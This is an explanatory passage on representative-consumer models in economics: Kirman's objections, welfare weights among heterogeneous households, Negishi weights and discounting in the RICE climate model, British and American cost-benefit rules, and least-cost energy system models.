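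Such patterns are possible because a change in prices also redistributes income. If bread becomes more expensive, people who own bread become richer, and total demand shifts towards whatever they like to buy. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the result holds even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

These proofs show what could happen, but demand in real economies may be more regular. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if people's tastes are spread out enough, total demand can have a single, stable equilibrium. People in his example must stay within their budgets but needn't maximise anything. Jerison notes that national spending data rarely fail tests of consistency. However, most countries grow richer over time and could seldom have afforded this year's purchases on last year's budget, so the tests have few chances to detect an inconsistency.

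The evidence from household data is clearer. Cherchye and colleagues followed 342 Spanish couples for five quarters and recorded their spending on 15 kinds of goods and services. In every couple, the husband worked full-time and the wife was outside the labour force. Taken one at a time, 326 of the households behaved as if they were maximising a utility function. But a single representative consumer of Gorman's kind couldn't account for those 326 households together.

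The researchers then grouped households by characteristics such as age, schooling and number of children. None of the 34 groups with more than one household passed the test, even though some contained only two. When they grouped households by their spending patterns instead, they needed 90 to 103 representatives, or about one for every three households.

The test requires an exact fit, so a purchase that a family forgot to record can look like a difference in tastes. A representative consumer might still be a good approximation. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith built a model with many unequal households in which average wealth predicted the economy's path almost perfectly. The Spanish results rule out exact aggregation for these families, but they don't measure the forecasting error from treating them as one consumer.

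### Kirman's four objections

Kirman concluded that the representative agent deserved "a decent burial". An economy with one consumer has no trade, and he considered such a model unsuitable for studying unemployment, which he saw as a coordination failure. His four main objections apply even to questions that don't involve trade or coordination.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result supports the objection that economists have no plausible formal reason to assume a population behaves like a single maximiser. Another objection is that a representative consumer who fits the economy today may not fit it after a policy change. Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe studied rules requiring investors to put up more of their own money when they borrow to buy shares. In their model, the rules affected only some investors. After the change, total purchases matched those of a different representative, so using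 the old one would have given the wrong answer about share prices.

Kirman also argued that treating the economy as one consumer makes tests hard to interpret. For example, the permanent income hypothesis holds that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. American consumption reacts less to changes in income than the hypothesis predicts for a single consumer. But Richard Clarida found that a population of different ages can produce this pattern even if every person follows the hypothesis. The data may therefore contradict only the assumption of a single consumer, not the hypothesis itself.

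The remaining objection, about welfare, is that a representative consumer can make exactly the same purchases as the population and still prefer situation Y to situation X, even though every person prefers X to Y.

Kirman illustrates this with a diagram of two people buying two goods in two situations, X and Y. In each situation both people face the same budget line, and the lines for X and Y cross because relative prices differ. Each person is better off with what they choose in X than with what they choose in Y. The representative consumer buys the sum of the two people's purchases in each situation.

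The reversal can happen only if the pair couldn't have afforded Y's total in situation X. If they could, the representative's choice in X would show that it prefers X, as they do. They also couldn't have afforded X's total in situation Y. If they could, at least one of them could have bought their own X bundle in Y but chose something else, and that person wouldn't prefer X.

The two totals therefore don't show which situation the representative prefers, because that depends on what it would buy at other prices. Kirman draws indifference curves (lines joining bundles that the representative ranks equally) that are consistent with both totals but place Y's total on a higher curve. The representative then buys what the two people together buy but prefers the situation that both of them consider worse.

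### How large the disagreement can be

In 1984, Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example of a conflict between a representative consumer and the people it represents. A payment of less than 0.5 per cent of total income would have brought the representative into agreement with them. Jerison's 1997 paper contains an example with a much larger conflict.

In the larger example, two people, Jack and Kay, have equal incomes, and the price of one good doubles. Each needs 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before. We can find how much the representative consumer needs by raising the price in small steps and each time adding just enough income for it to afford its current purchases. The total compensation therefore depends on how much of the good Jack and Kay buy at each step.

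When the price has risen by half, Jack needs 38.7 per cent more income and Kay needs 37.5 per cent. Because they always receive equal incomes, compensation that is right on average leaves Jack slightly short. Jerison gave both of them preferences that make their purchases very sensitive to a small shortfall. A 1 per cent fall in Jack's standard of living cuts his purchases of the good by 63 per cent, and a 2 per cent fall cuts them by 98 per cent.

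As Jack buys less, the representative needs less compensation for the next price rise. This leaves Kay short as well, so she also cuts back. By the time the price has risen by about a fifth, both have almost stopped buying the good, so further increases add almost nothing to the compensation. The representative ends up needing only 12 per cent more income, so Jack and Kay each need a total income 56 per cent higher than the representative does (1.75/1.12). Jack and Kay would both refuse a doubled price with 50 per cent more income, but the representative would accept it.

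Jack and Kay's preferences are very unusual. If the price of the other good rises, they feel poorer, nearly give up the first good and buy more of the other one. Economists have found few examples of Giffen goods, which people buy more of when the price rises. Jerison (2006), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, shows that a conflict this large can arise only if one of the goods is a Giffen good for the representative consumer.

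Most macroeconomic models give their representative consumer homothetic preferences, which rule out large conflicts between its welfare and that of the people it represents when price changes are of the usual size. Suppose the representative always spends half its budget on each of two goods, and one price doubles. It then needs 41 per cent more income to be as well off as before. If total income rose by 50 per cent, the population could still afford everything it used to buy, so at least one person would be no worse off. The representative can therefore be better off while everyone is worse off only if total income rises by between 41 and 50 per cent, and the top of that range is only about 6 per cent above the income the representative needs.

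For Lucas's comparison of growth rates, the largest conflict Jerison constructed was just under 3.4 per cent. So the representative consumer's willingness to give up 42 per cent of its consumption doesn't come from preferences that everyone it represents would reject. Kirman is right that the reversal is possible, but it matters little for the models that macroeconomists mostly use.

### When some people gain and others lose

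Requiring the representative consumer to agree with a unanimous population is a weak test, because few policies benefit everyone or harm everyone. Suppose Hugh and Iris still have £80 and £20 but now have identical, homothetic tastes. They meet Gorman's condition, and the representative consumer shares their preference whenever they agree. A reform then gives Hugh £2 and takes £1 from Iris. The representative consumer prefers the reform because total income rises from £100 to £101. A planner who gave equal weight to Hugh's and Iris's logarithmic utilities would reject it, because the sum of the logarithms of their incomes falls. The test does not apply to this reform because Hugh and Iris disagree about it.

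James Dow and Sérgio Werlang proved in 1988 that a representative consumer who passes this test ranks outcomes as some social welfare function would, though it may not be one that anyone would want to defend. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that a country can also behave like one consumer even though its income distribution isn't optimal for any social welfare function. The fact that a country spends like one consumer is therefore not evidence that its income is well distributed.

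A model with a representative consumer can also fail to show a gain for everyone. Suppose Hugh and Iris each have an even chance of getting £80 or £20, and one always gets £80 when the other gets £20. They agree to share equally, so each has £50 for certain. With logarithmic utility, each values the gamble the same as a certain £40, so each gains the equivalent of £10 by sharing. Total income is £100 either way, so the utility of a representative consumer that depends only on the total doesn't change.

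### Welfare weights in models with many households

Many recent macroeconomic models contain a large number of households with different incomes, savings and risks, so the modeller has to choose how much weight to give each household's utility. Dávila and Schaab (2022), in *Welfare Assessments with Heterogeneous Individuals*, convert these choices into the value they place on an extra unit of consumption for each person. In a weighted sum of utilities, this value is the person's welfare weight (which they call a Pareto weight) multiplied by the utility the person gets from the extra unit.

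With logarithmic utility, an extra pound adds 1/80 to Hugh's utility and 1/20 to Iris's, so under equal welfare weights a pound for Iris counts four times as much as one for Hugh. The table applies their method to the reform that gives Hugh £2 and takes £1 from Iris. It scales the values so that a pound counts as 1 on average, and treats the changes as small.

| Welfare weights (Hugh, Iris) | Value of £1 to Hugh | Value of £1 to Iris | Efficiency | Redistribution | Total |
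|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the weights match the two incomes, and the result is the same as the representative consumer's. With these utilities, treating every pound alike gives Hugh's utility four times the weight of Iris's, so it does judge between people, even though it can look like a way to avoid doing so.

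The published version, *Welfare Assessments with Heterogeneous Individuals* (Dávila and Schaab, 2025), divides efficiency into changes in the total, better sharing of risk, and better sharing over time. The earlier version shows that models with one consumer capture only changes in the total. It also shows that planners who base social welfare on individual utilities can disagree only about redistribution once their judgements are in these units. Two economists can therefore agree that Hugh and Iris's reform has an efficiency gain of 1 and disagree only about how much weight to give Iris's loss.

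Whether a transfer counts as insurance or redistribution depends on when it is assessed. Before Hugh and Iris know who will have £80, sharing equally is insurance that both want. Once they know, the same £30 payment is redistribution, and the richer person may object. Dávila and Schaab find a similar pattern in a simulated economy. For a planner who weights everyone equally, most of the gain from transfers comes from risk-sharing when income shocks are temporary, but from redistribution when they are very persistent.

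The choice of welfare weights can account for most of a policy's measured benefit. *Bailouts and Redistribution* (2025) states its welfare weight and divides the gains from the best policy into efficiency, insurance and redistribution. Redistribution provides most of the gain in many of the economic conditions it considers. The redistribution gain falls to zero at a particular ratio of deposits to capital, which depends on the weight. A reader who rejects the weight has reason to doubt much of the reported gain, even if the rest of the model is right.

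Central banks face the same question. A central bank that maximised an equally weighted sum of utilities could have a reason to keep interest rates low just to help people in debt, even if this overheated the economy. According to *Inherited Wage Dispersion and Optimal Discretion in a Dual-Rigidity TANK Model* (2026), Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf find only a limited role for redistribution through interest rates and a larger one for government transfers. A central bank could therefore care about inequality and still leave most redistribution to the government.

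Some economists try to infer the weights from what governments do. Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025), in *The Welfare of Nations*, looked for the social welfare function that would make each country's taxes and public debt optimal. They found that France's function puts more weight on people with low incomes, while the United States' puts more on people with high incomes. Like a couple's bargaining weight, the higher weight on rich Americans may only reflect their influence, in this case over tax law.

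Hammitt (2026) argues that we have no objective way to compare wellbeing between people, so analysts have to choose weights by judgement. Baqaee and Burstein (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents*, avoid weights by asking how much labour and other resources would be left over if the winners compensated the losers. Results from one-consumer models then also hold for populations with different preferences, if they are read as statements about productivity. In the reform, Hugh could give Iris £1 and still be £1 ahead, so the economy could make both as well off as before with about 1 per cent of its resources to spare. As with Kaldor's test, though, Iris is left with £19 if Hugh doesn't pay.

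## A climate model: whose losses weigh most

DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s, represents the whole world as one consumer, just as macroeconomists represent a country as one consumer. It therefore counts a flood in Bangladesh the same as an equally expensive flood in Florida. In 1996 Nordhaus and Zili Yang published RICE, a version that divides the world into regions, so they had to decide how much a loss in each region should count.

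### From emissions to welfare

The 2010 version of RICE has twelve regions and runs from 2005 to 2595. Each region produces goods, and production releases carbon dioxide. A region can spend some of its output on cutting emissions (abatement). The remaining emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output everywhere. People consume what is left after abatement, climate damage and investment.

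The modeller then searches for the emissions cuts, in every region and period, that

maximise Σₜ Σᵢ Lᵢₜ βᵗ αᵢₜ u(cᵢₜ).

Here L is the population of region i in year t, and c is consumption per person. The yearly discount factor β is slightly below one, and α is the region's welfare weight. All regions share the same utility function u, in which each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before.

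Cutting emissions by one more tonne in Germany lowers Germans' consumption now and reduces damage to people in every region for centuries. Under the best plan, the weighted loss from the last tonne cut equals the weighted gain.

### How Negishi weights work

Suppose the world has two regions with equal populations. Each person consumes $60,000 a year in the North and $10,000 in the South, and utility is logarithmic, so an extra dollar adds six times as much utility in the South. If the model weights everyone's utility equally and allows transfers, the best plan moves money south until everyone consumes $35,000.

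Climate modellers didn't want this result. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes Yang and Nordhaus's complaint that, with equal weights, capital from the richest region "inundates" the model's small channels for sharing technology. Other modellers feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

Their solution came from Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that a competitive market outcome also maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weight on each person is one divided by their marginal utility, the amount that an extra dollar adds to their utility at that outcome:

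αᵢ = 1/u′(cᵢ).

With logarithmic utility, u′ is 1/c, so the weight equals consumption. A northerner's utility gets a weight of 60,000 and a southerner's gets 10,000. An extra dollar now adds 1 to the weighted sum in either region (60,000 × 1/60,000 in the North and 10,000 × 1/10,000 in the South). Moving a dollar between them leaves the sum unchanged, so the planner has no reason to do it. The weights of 8/9 and 1/9 that reproduced Anna's and Ben's separate budgets work the same way.

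The right weights and the solution depend on each other, so modellers run the model once without transfers, calculate each region's marginal utility, and run it again with the resulting weights. They repeat this if necessary until the weights settle.

Negishi weights also produce a single carbon price. Suppose that one tonne less of carbon dioxide spares the North $20 of damage and the South $10. Since a dollar counts the same everywhere, the planner cuts emissions in each region until the last tonne costs

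$20 + $10 = $30.

A worldwide carbon price of $30 would achieve this, because firms cut emissions whenever that is cheaper than paying the price. It would also achieve the total cut at the lowest cost in money. But the South's $10 counts half as much as the North's $20, although it is three times as large as a share of each region's income.

### An algorithm or a recommendation

Nordhaus defends the method as a descriptive tool for calculating what competitive markets would do if emissions carried the right price. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) quotes him as saying that if the distribution of wealth is unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". Nordhaus and Yang also thought large transfers between countries were politically unrealistic, and wanted a single carbon price to keep abatement costs down.

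Stanton objects that the weights treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions, and that most people who use the results don't know this. A minister who reads that a carbon price is "optimal" probably won't realise that it is optimal only if incomes stay as unequal as they are.

Stanton also finds the models inconsistent. They count a dollar as worth less to a richer future generation, which makes abatement look expensive for today's poorer one, but they count it the same in rich and poor regions.

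On Nordhaus's positive reading, this isn't really inconsistent, because both parts of the model imitate market prices. A dollar invested today earns interest and grows to more than a dollar in a century, while a dollar in Texas exchanges for a dollar in Chad. The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the result as advice, because they need an ethical reason for favouring a poor generation over a rich one but not favouring a poor region over a rich one.

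The argument about political realism is weaker. If governments won't make large transfers, a modeller can add a constraint that rules them out and still weight everyone's utility equally. Lang recommends this approach, which separates the judgement about what governments can do from the judgement about whose welfare matters.

The efficient carbon price depends on who has the money. Poor people can't pay much to avoid climate damage, and would pay more if they were richer, so redistribution would generally change the amount of abatement that is efficient. This weakens another defence, that economists should find the efficient price and leave governments to redistribute income if they want to.

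Francis Dennig and Johannes Emmerling found a more technical fault, and later developed their criticism with David Anthoff. Negishi gave each person one weight for all time, but RICE recalculates the weights in every period. This changes how the model trades off a region's present against its future.

Suppose consumption doubles over thirty years in one region and grows by a quarter in another. With logarithmic utility, and before any discounting of utility itself, a dollar in thirty years is worth 50 cents now in the first region and 80 cents in the second. RICE instead applies a common average, say 65 cents, to both. This gives future consumption more weight than people in the first region would give it, and less than people in the second would.

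Lang notes that Anthoff and colleagues showed that the resulting plan is not Pareto efficient. This weakens Nordhaus's defence, because the algorithm doesn't quite find the market outcome that is supposed to justify it.

### Equal weights without transfers

Lang tested how much the weights matter by running RICE with Negishi weights and then with equal weights, allowing no transfers between regions in either case. Lang first required the same carbon price everywhere and then let each region have its own.

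In the two-region example, one tonne less of carbon dioxide adds 20/60,000 + 10/10,000, or about 0.00133, to the equally weighted sum of utilities. If each region can have its own carbon price, the planner cuts emissions in each region until cutting the last tonne lowers that region's utility by the same amount, which is equivalent to $80 in the North and $13 in the South.

If both regions must have the same price, it also matters where the cuts happen. Let s be the South's share of the extra cuts when the price rises. The best single price is then

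(20u′_N + 10u′_S) / ((1 − s)u′_N + su′_S),

where u′_N and u′_S are the marginal utilities in the two regions. The top line is the value of the damage avoided by an extra tonne of cuts, and the bottom line is the utility lost for each dollar that the tonne costs.

| Version of the example | Price in the North | Price in the South |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $30 | $30 |
| Equal weights, one price, South makes 1/7 of extra cuts | $47 | $47 |
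| Equal weights, one price, South makes 1/3 of extra cuts | $30 | $30 |
| Equal weights, one price, South makes 1/2 of extra cuts | $23 | $23 |
| Equal weights, separate prices | $80 | $13 |

The South suffers a third of the damage, so a higher price benefits it on balance if it makes less than a third of the extra cuts. Equal weights then raise the price, but they lower it if the South makes more than a third, because a higher price would hurt it. With separate prices, total abatement rises unless the South makes more than three-quarters of the extra cuts.

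In Lang's main simulations, equal weights led to lower emissions. The prices are in 2022 dollars.

| Result in RICE | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one price | Equal weights, separate prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025, per tonne | $25 | $29 | $5 (Africa) to $338 (United States) |
| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |
| Cumulative industrial emissions, compared with Negishi weights | – | 5% lower | 21% lower |

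The single price rises by about 15 per cent, mostly because of Africa. Under Negishi weights, the welfare of an American in 2025 counts about 70 times as much as that of an African. Africa also has the largest climate damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. When Lang left Africa out of the equally weighted sum, the best price was almost the same as with Negishi weights. Giving Africa the same damage function as the United States also returned peak warming to 3.00°C.

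The 15 per cent therefore depends heavily on one region's damage estimates in a model from 2010. Concern for the poor doesn't always raise the carbon price. In one of Lang's simpler calculations, where the poor region suffers half as much damage relative to its income and can increase its cuts more cheaply, equal weights lower the price by 29 per cent. Faster economic growth in poor countries can also weaken the case for a higher price, because the people who suffer the later damage will be less poor.

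### One dollar, one vote

Lang also asks which worldwide price each region would choose. If the South makes a seventh of any extra cuts, in line with its share of world income, the North would choose $23 and the South $70. At $23, the damage the North avoids from one more tonne of global cuts equals its own share of the cost. The South would choose a higher price because the North makes most of the cuts.

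The income-weighted average of these two prices is the Negishi price of $30, and the population-weighted average is $47, the best single price under equal weights. Lang describes the two results as "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote". The economist Alan Manne had already written in 1999 that a region's Negishi weight could be read as its "dollar voting rights". The match is exact in this example because damage per tonne is constant, utility is logarithmic and each region's cuts are proportional to its income. In RICE it is only approximate.

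The carbon prices that regions prefer in RICE don't divide neatly between rich and poor. Africa would choose $64 a tonne in 2025 and the European Union $63, while the United States would choose $30, India $29, China $13 and Russia $7. The European Union's preference is high partly because its own emissions cuts increase relatively little as the price rises, so other regions make more of the extra cuts.

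The plan with separate prices reduces emissions much more, but it leaves cheap cuts undone. An American firm would spend up to $338 to avoid a tonne of emissions, while an African firm would not spend $6 to do the same. If the American firm paid the African one $50 to avoid a tonne on its behalf, both would gain.

The plan is therefore efficient only if such payments are impossible. Some already happen through carbon markets and climate finance, and a single carbon price combined with payments to poor countries could leave both sides better off. It is also hard to see why American voters would accept a $338 carbon price more readily than foreign aid.

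The large difference between regional prices also affects estimates of the social cost of carbon, the value of the harm done by one more tonne. An equity-weighted estimate gives a dollar of harm more weight when it falls on a poor person. To express the estimate in money, the analyst must choose whose dollars to use. The 0.00133 of utility in the two-region example is worth $80 to a northerner, $13 to a southerner and $47 to someone with the average income. Lang's regional prices have the same meaning, so under that plan the harm from one tonne is worth $338 in American consumption and $5 in African consumption. An equity-weighted figure may be high partly because the analyst chose a rich country's money as the unit.

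### Losses a century away

Climate policy costs money now and prevents damage mostly later. To compare the two, economists usually use the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the yearly discount rate on money, and ρ, the rate of pure time preference, is the discount applied to utility only because it arrives later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If marginal utility is c^(−η), where c is consumption per person, and c grows by 2 per cent a year, an extra dollar loses about 2η per cent of its value each year.

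The best-known disagreement is between Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review for the British government, and Nordhaus. Stern thought future people's welfare matters as much as ours, and set ρ just above zero to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose ρ and η together so that the model's interest rates would match market returns.

| | ρ | η | g | r | $1 million loss in 100 years counts today as |
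|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The difference in ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although people often present this as a dispute about ρ. The loss would count as $63,000 if Stern had used Nordhaus's ρ and kept everything else, but only $18,000 if he had kept his own ρ and used Nordhaus's η and g. Much of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about how rich our descendants will be and how much that should matter.

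Still, ρ can matter more than the regional weights. When Lang lowered it from 1.5 to 0.1 per cent, the price under Negishi weights rose from $25 to about $100. Switching to equal weights then raised the single price by another 21 per cent.

Nordhaus has since changed his approach. In the 2023 version of DICE, he and Lint Barrage use an η of 0.95 and add a premium for risk, assuming that cutting emissions is about half as risky as an ordinary investment. Their discount rate starts at roughly 4.5 per cent.

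### One number with three jobs

Besides the discount for a richer future, η sets the model's aversion to risk and to inequality between people alive at the same time.

| η | Added to the discount rate if growth is 2% | Value of $1 to someone ten times poorer | Sure income as good as an even chance of 20 or 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | $10 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 3 points | $32 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 4 points | $100 | 32 |

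A modeller who cares a great deal about poverty might raise η and find that the optimal climate policy becomes weaker. With a ρ of 0.1 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, raising η from 1 to 2 reduces the present value of a $1 million loss in a century from $125,000 to $18,000 if people of average income bear it. But if people with a tenth of the average income bear it, the present value rises from $1.25 million to about $1.8 million, because they would still be poorer than the average person today.

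It therefore matters who within each region suffers the damage. In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (2015), Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues added rich and poor groups to the regions of RICE. They concluded that if the poor are more vulnerable, this could affect the best carbon price as much as the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus does.

Economists can also use different numbers for the three jobs. In *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Anthoff and Emmerling separate aversion to inequality between regions from aversion to inequality over time. One way is to replace each year's unequal incomes with a single income that the planner would consider just as good if everyone received it. In the two-region world, that income is $35,000 if the planner ignores inequality and about $24,500 if the planner values money logarithmically. The planner then uses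 a separate η to compare these incomes across years. The ordinary social cost of carbon and the equity-weighted one are both special cases of their method.

In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin provided a way to treat risk separately from time. The planner first uses one number, for risk aversion, to convert each uncertain future into an equally good certain one, then uses a second number to compare that certain future with the present. The planner can therefore be very cautious about disasters without heavily discounting a prosperous future.

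Using separate numbers makes the choices involved more explicit, but the numbers are harder to justify from evidence. A household's insurance purchases may show how it feels about risk, but not how much it thinks the rich should sacrifice for the poor. Some planners would also give priority to the worse off even after accounting for money being more useful to them. *Priority for the worse off and the social cost of carbon* applies such a rule in RICE, without discounting later generations, and compares it with the usual discounted sum of utilities.

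### Catastrophic risk

Requiring a minimum can protect a farm family from a bad harvest. In 2009 Martin Weitzman asked what happens when the bad outcome is the collapse of the whole economy and nobody knows how likely that is.

Suppose η is 2 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level. An extra dollar would then be worth 100 times as much as it is now, so this possibility adds 1 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. A 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level, where a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much, adds another 10. If each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely, the next ones add 100, then 1,000, and the total has no limit.

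If each further fall were a thousand times less likely, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and would add up to only about 1.1. Weitzman argued that we can't rule out the first pattern because we have little evidence about extreme warming. In that case, a cost-benefit analysis could recommend giving up almost everything today to preserve a little consumption in the worst case.

Nordhaus replied that the result depends on the special assumptions that extreme outcomes stay likely enough and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With such a utility function, people would give up nearly all their income to remove a tiny risk of an asteroid strike, which nobody does. Governments may also have time to cut emissions faster if warming turns out worse than expected.

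These replies make an infinite answer implausible, but they don't determine the right finite one. If the analyst ignores falls to below a hundredth of today's consumption, the total in the example is 11. Including one more step raises it to 111. Weitzman accepted that the sum has to stop somewhere. His main point, which Nordhaus's criticism doesn't refute, was that the choice of where to stop can dominate the result.

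A planner can avoid the calculation by limiting the chance of catastrophe directly, for example with an emissions cap. Someone still has to choose the limit, but the choice no longer depends on a utility function's value near zero.

In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* adds 1 percentage point to the discount rate for catastrophic risk, including the chance that a natural disaster disrupts a project's benefits. This addition also covers the tendency of benefits to arrive when people are well off. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend subtracting half a point from the basic rate instead, because money saved for the future would be especially valuable after a disaster.

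Both adjustments can make sense. A disaster may destroy a new railway, which is a reason to value the railway less, but it makes a grain reserve more valuable. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a discount rate of 3 per cent for most projects and 1.5 per cent for "social insurance" projects that pay most in bad times, such as preparation for pandemics.

It is unclear which of the two rates suits climate policy. Cutting emissions brings the largest benefits when people are rich if the world warms most because economies have grown quickly, but when people need help if warming itself makes them poor. Over a century, the choice of rate changes the value of avoided damage more than fourfold.

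### Income weights in British and American rules

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to judging public projects, lets officials give more weight to gains for poorer households. The weight is

(national median income / the group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for household size. A pound counts as £2.46 for a group with half the median income and as 41p for a group with twice the median. Officials who use these weights must also show the unweighted result. Stanton recommended something similar for climate models, so that readers could see how much of a result comes from the weights.

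The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of η, but the Treasury's discount rate uses an η of 1. A pound counts as 41p if it goes to someone living today on twice the median income, while the growth part of the discount rate would count it as 50p if it went to a future generation twice as rich as today's. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both. They describe the two numbers as conceptually similar and want simple guidance, although separate numbers would let the government care more about inequality today than about inequality between generations.

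Their review was independent, and HM Treasury has published its own response. The table compares how much a loss of 1 million that occurs 100 years from now counts today under their recommendations and under other official rules, in pounds for Britain and dollars for the United States.

| Rule | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 51,000 |
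| Freeman and Groom, most projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | 78,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 339,000 |
| United States, 2003 rules | 3% | 52,000 |
| United States, 2003 rules | 7% | 1,200 |
| United States, 2023 rules (revoked) | 2%, falling later | over 138,000 |

Britain's Green Book generally counts only effects on UK residents, with exceptions such as foreign aid. A poor family in Leeds gets extra weight, while a much poorer family in Chad normally gets no weight, except to the extent that the government's separate carbon price reflects harm abroad. In the early 2000s, however, Britain used a social cost of carbon that gave extra weight to losses in poor countries.

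The US government briefly moved towards income weights. From 2003, Circular A-4, its guidance on judging regulations, told agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent and to describe who gains and loses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a new version in November 2023. According to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, it dropped the 7 per cent rate and introduced long-term rates falling from 2.0 to 1.1 per cent. It also allowed agencies to weight gains and losses by income. At the suggested η of 1.4, a dollar gained or lost by a household with half the median income would count as about $2.64.

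Critics argued that the weights would stop cost-benefit analysis from being a test of efficiency. As one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, Cordes (2026) took a more favourable view, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

The new version didn't last long enough to change much. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. The White House ordered OMB to revoke it that month, and OMB restored the 2003 version in February. EPA therefore used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent in the analysis of its vehicle standards.

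Agencies that follow the 2003 rules usually add up dollars without weighting them by income. As with Hugh and Iris, this gives a richer person's utility more weight. Within any one year, an ordinary American cost-benefit analysis therefore weights people's utility in the same way as a climate model with Negishi weights.

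## An energy plan: least cost and what it leaves out

Governments and grid operators use energy system models to work out which power stations to close and how to heat people's homes. A climate model can be used to recommend a carbon price, but it doesn't cover these choices. An energy system model finds the set of technologies that meets a country's demand for energy at the lowest total cost, whoever pays it.

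### One planner for millions of homes

TIMES and OSeMOSYS are two widely used programs for building these models. The modeller enters the cost, lifespan and efficiency of each technology, from gas turbines to home boilers, and the amount of heat, light and travel that people will want in future years. The computer then finds the investments and running hours that

minimise Σₜ (Iₜ + Fₜ + Mₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ.

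Here I is spending on new equipment in year t, F is spending on fuel, M is spending on maintenance, and r is the discount rate. Supply has to cover demand in every season and at every time of day, and no plant can produce more than its capacity allows. The modeller may also limit total emissions.

Suppose a gas plant costs £50 a year to own for each kilowatt of capacity and 10p per kilowatt-hour to run, while a nuclear plant costs £450 and 2p. Gas is cheaper unless the plant runs more than 5,000 hours a year. With only these two technologies, the least-cost plan uses nuclear power for demand that never stops and gas for cold evenings.

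*Formalizing best practice for energy system optimization modelling*, by DeCarolis, Daly and colleagues, describes a model's solution as what should happen if one rational decision-maker, acting for society, minimised cost. In the basic version, this planner also knows all future prices and demand. Tiny differences in cost can then shift a whole market. For example, if heat pumps become £1 cheaper than boilers over their lifetime, the planner may put one in every home.

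Minimising cost is the same as maximising welfare if demand is fixed, as Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen (2021) point out in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*. People get the same warm rooms and journeys under every plan, so the plans differ only in cost. But minimising cost gives a pound the same weight whoever pays it, as climate models with Negishi weights do.

Fixed demand also rules out using less energy. Some modellers let demand fall as prices rise, but they disagree about how far it would fall. DeCarolis and colleagues note that 10 of the 13 estimates in one British study lay outside the ranges in another.

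The planner's costs also differ from the bills that households pay, which include taxes and reflect subsidies. *Effects of system-blind prosumers in energy models* (2025) tests how much this matters for 10 million households that generate some of their own electricity. It compares a central planner's solution with the choices of households that minimise their own bills. Bills were similar in both cases. Households also generated a similar share of their own power under most tariffs, but the shares differed more when electricity prices varied fully with the market. When the households had electric cars, the planner's solution included smaller home batteries than the households chose.

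Real households don't reliably minimise their bills either. Huckebrink and Bertsch (2021), in *Integrating Behavioural Aspects in Energy System Modelling*, observe that public transport, cycling and small, efficient cars cost the least per kilometre but have the lowest market shares in many countries. People's choices may still be sensible, since a large car can be faster or more comfortable, but they make a least-cost plan a poor forecast of what people will buy.

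### Hurdle rates

Modellers often try to improve their forecasts by applying a higher discount rate, known as a hurdle rate, to particular purchases. According to DeCarolis and colleagues, households' decisions about energy efficiency can imply discount rates of 25 to 300 per cent.

Suppose a heat pump costs £6,000 more than a boiler and saves £600 a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the savings are worth about £7,480 today, so the planner installs the heat pump. At 25 per cent, they are worth about £2,370 and the planner keeps the boiler.

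The model may correctly predict that people will keep their boilers, but the plan is supposed to show what is best for society. The boilers are in it only because the modeller assumed that people would be reluctant to replace them. A minister who sees boilers in a "least-cost" plan without knowing this might conclude that subsidising heat pumps would waste money.

In this example, the hurdle rate has the same effect as adding about £5,100 to the price of a heat pump. As with Dana's car, the right treatment depends on how much of that sum represents real drawbacks, such as noise and building work. A single discount rate doesn't show this because it combines every reason for reluctance. Some modellers instead list each drawback separately, such as an electric car's limited range or the cost of fitting a home charger.

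Running the model twice would be clearer. The modeller could use a 25 per cent discount rate to predict what households will do without a new policy, then value the result at 5 per cent. Each boiler would then cost society about £1,480 more than a heat pump, before counting any hidden drawbacks, and a successful policy could save that amount.

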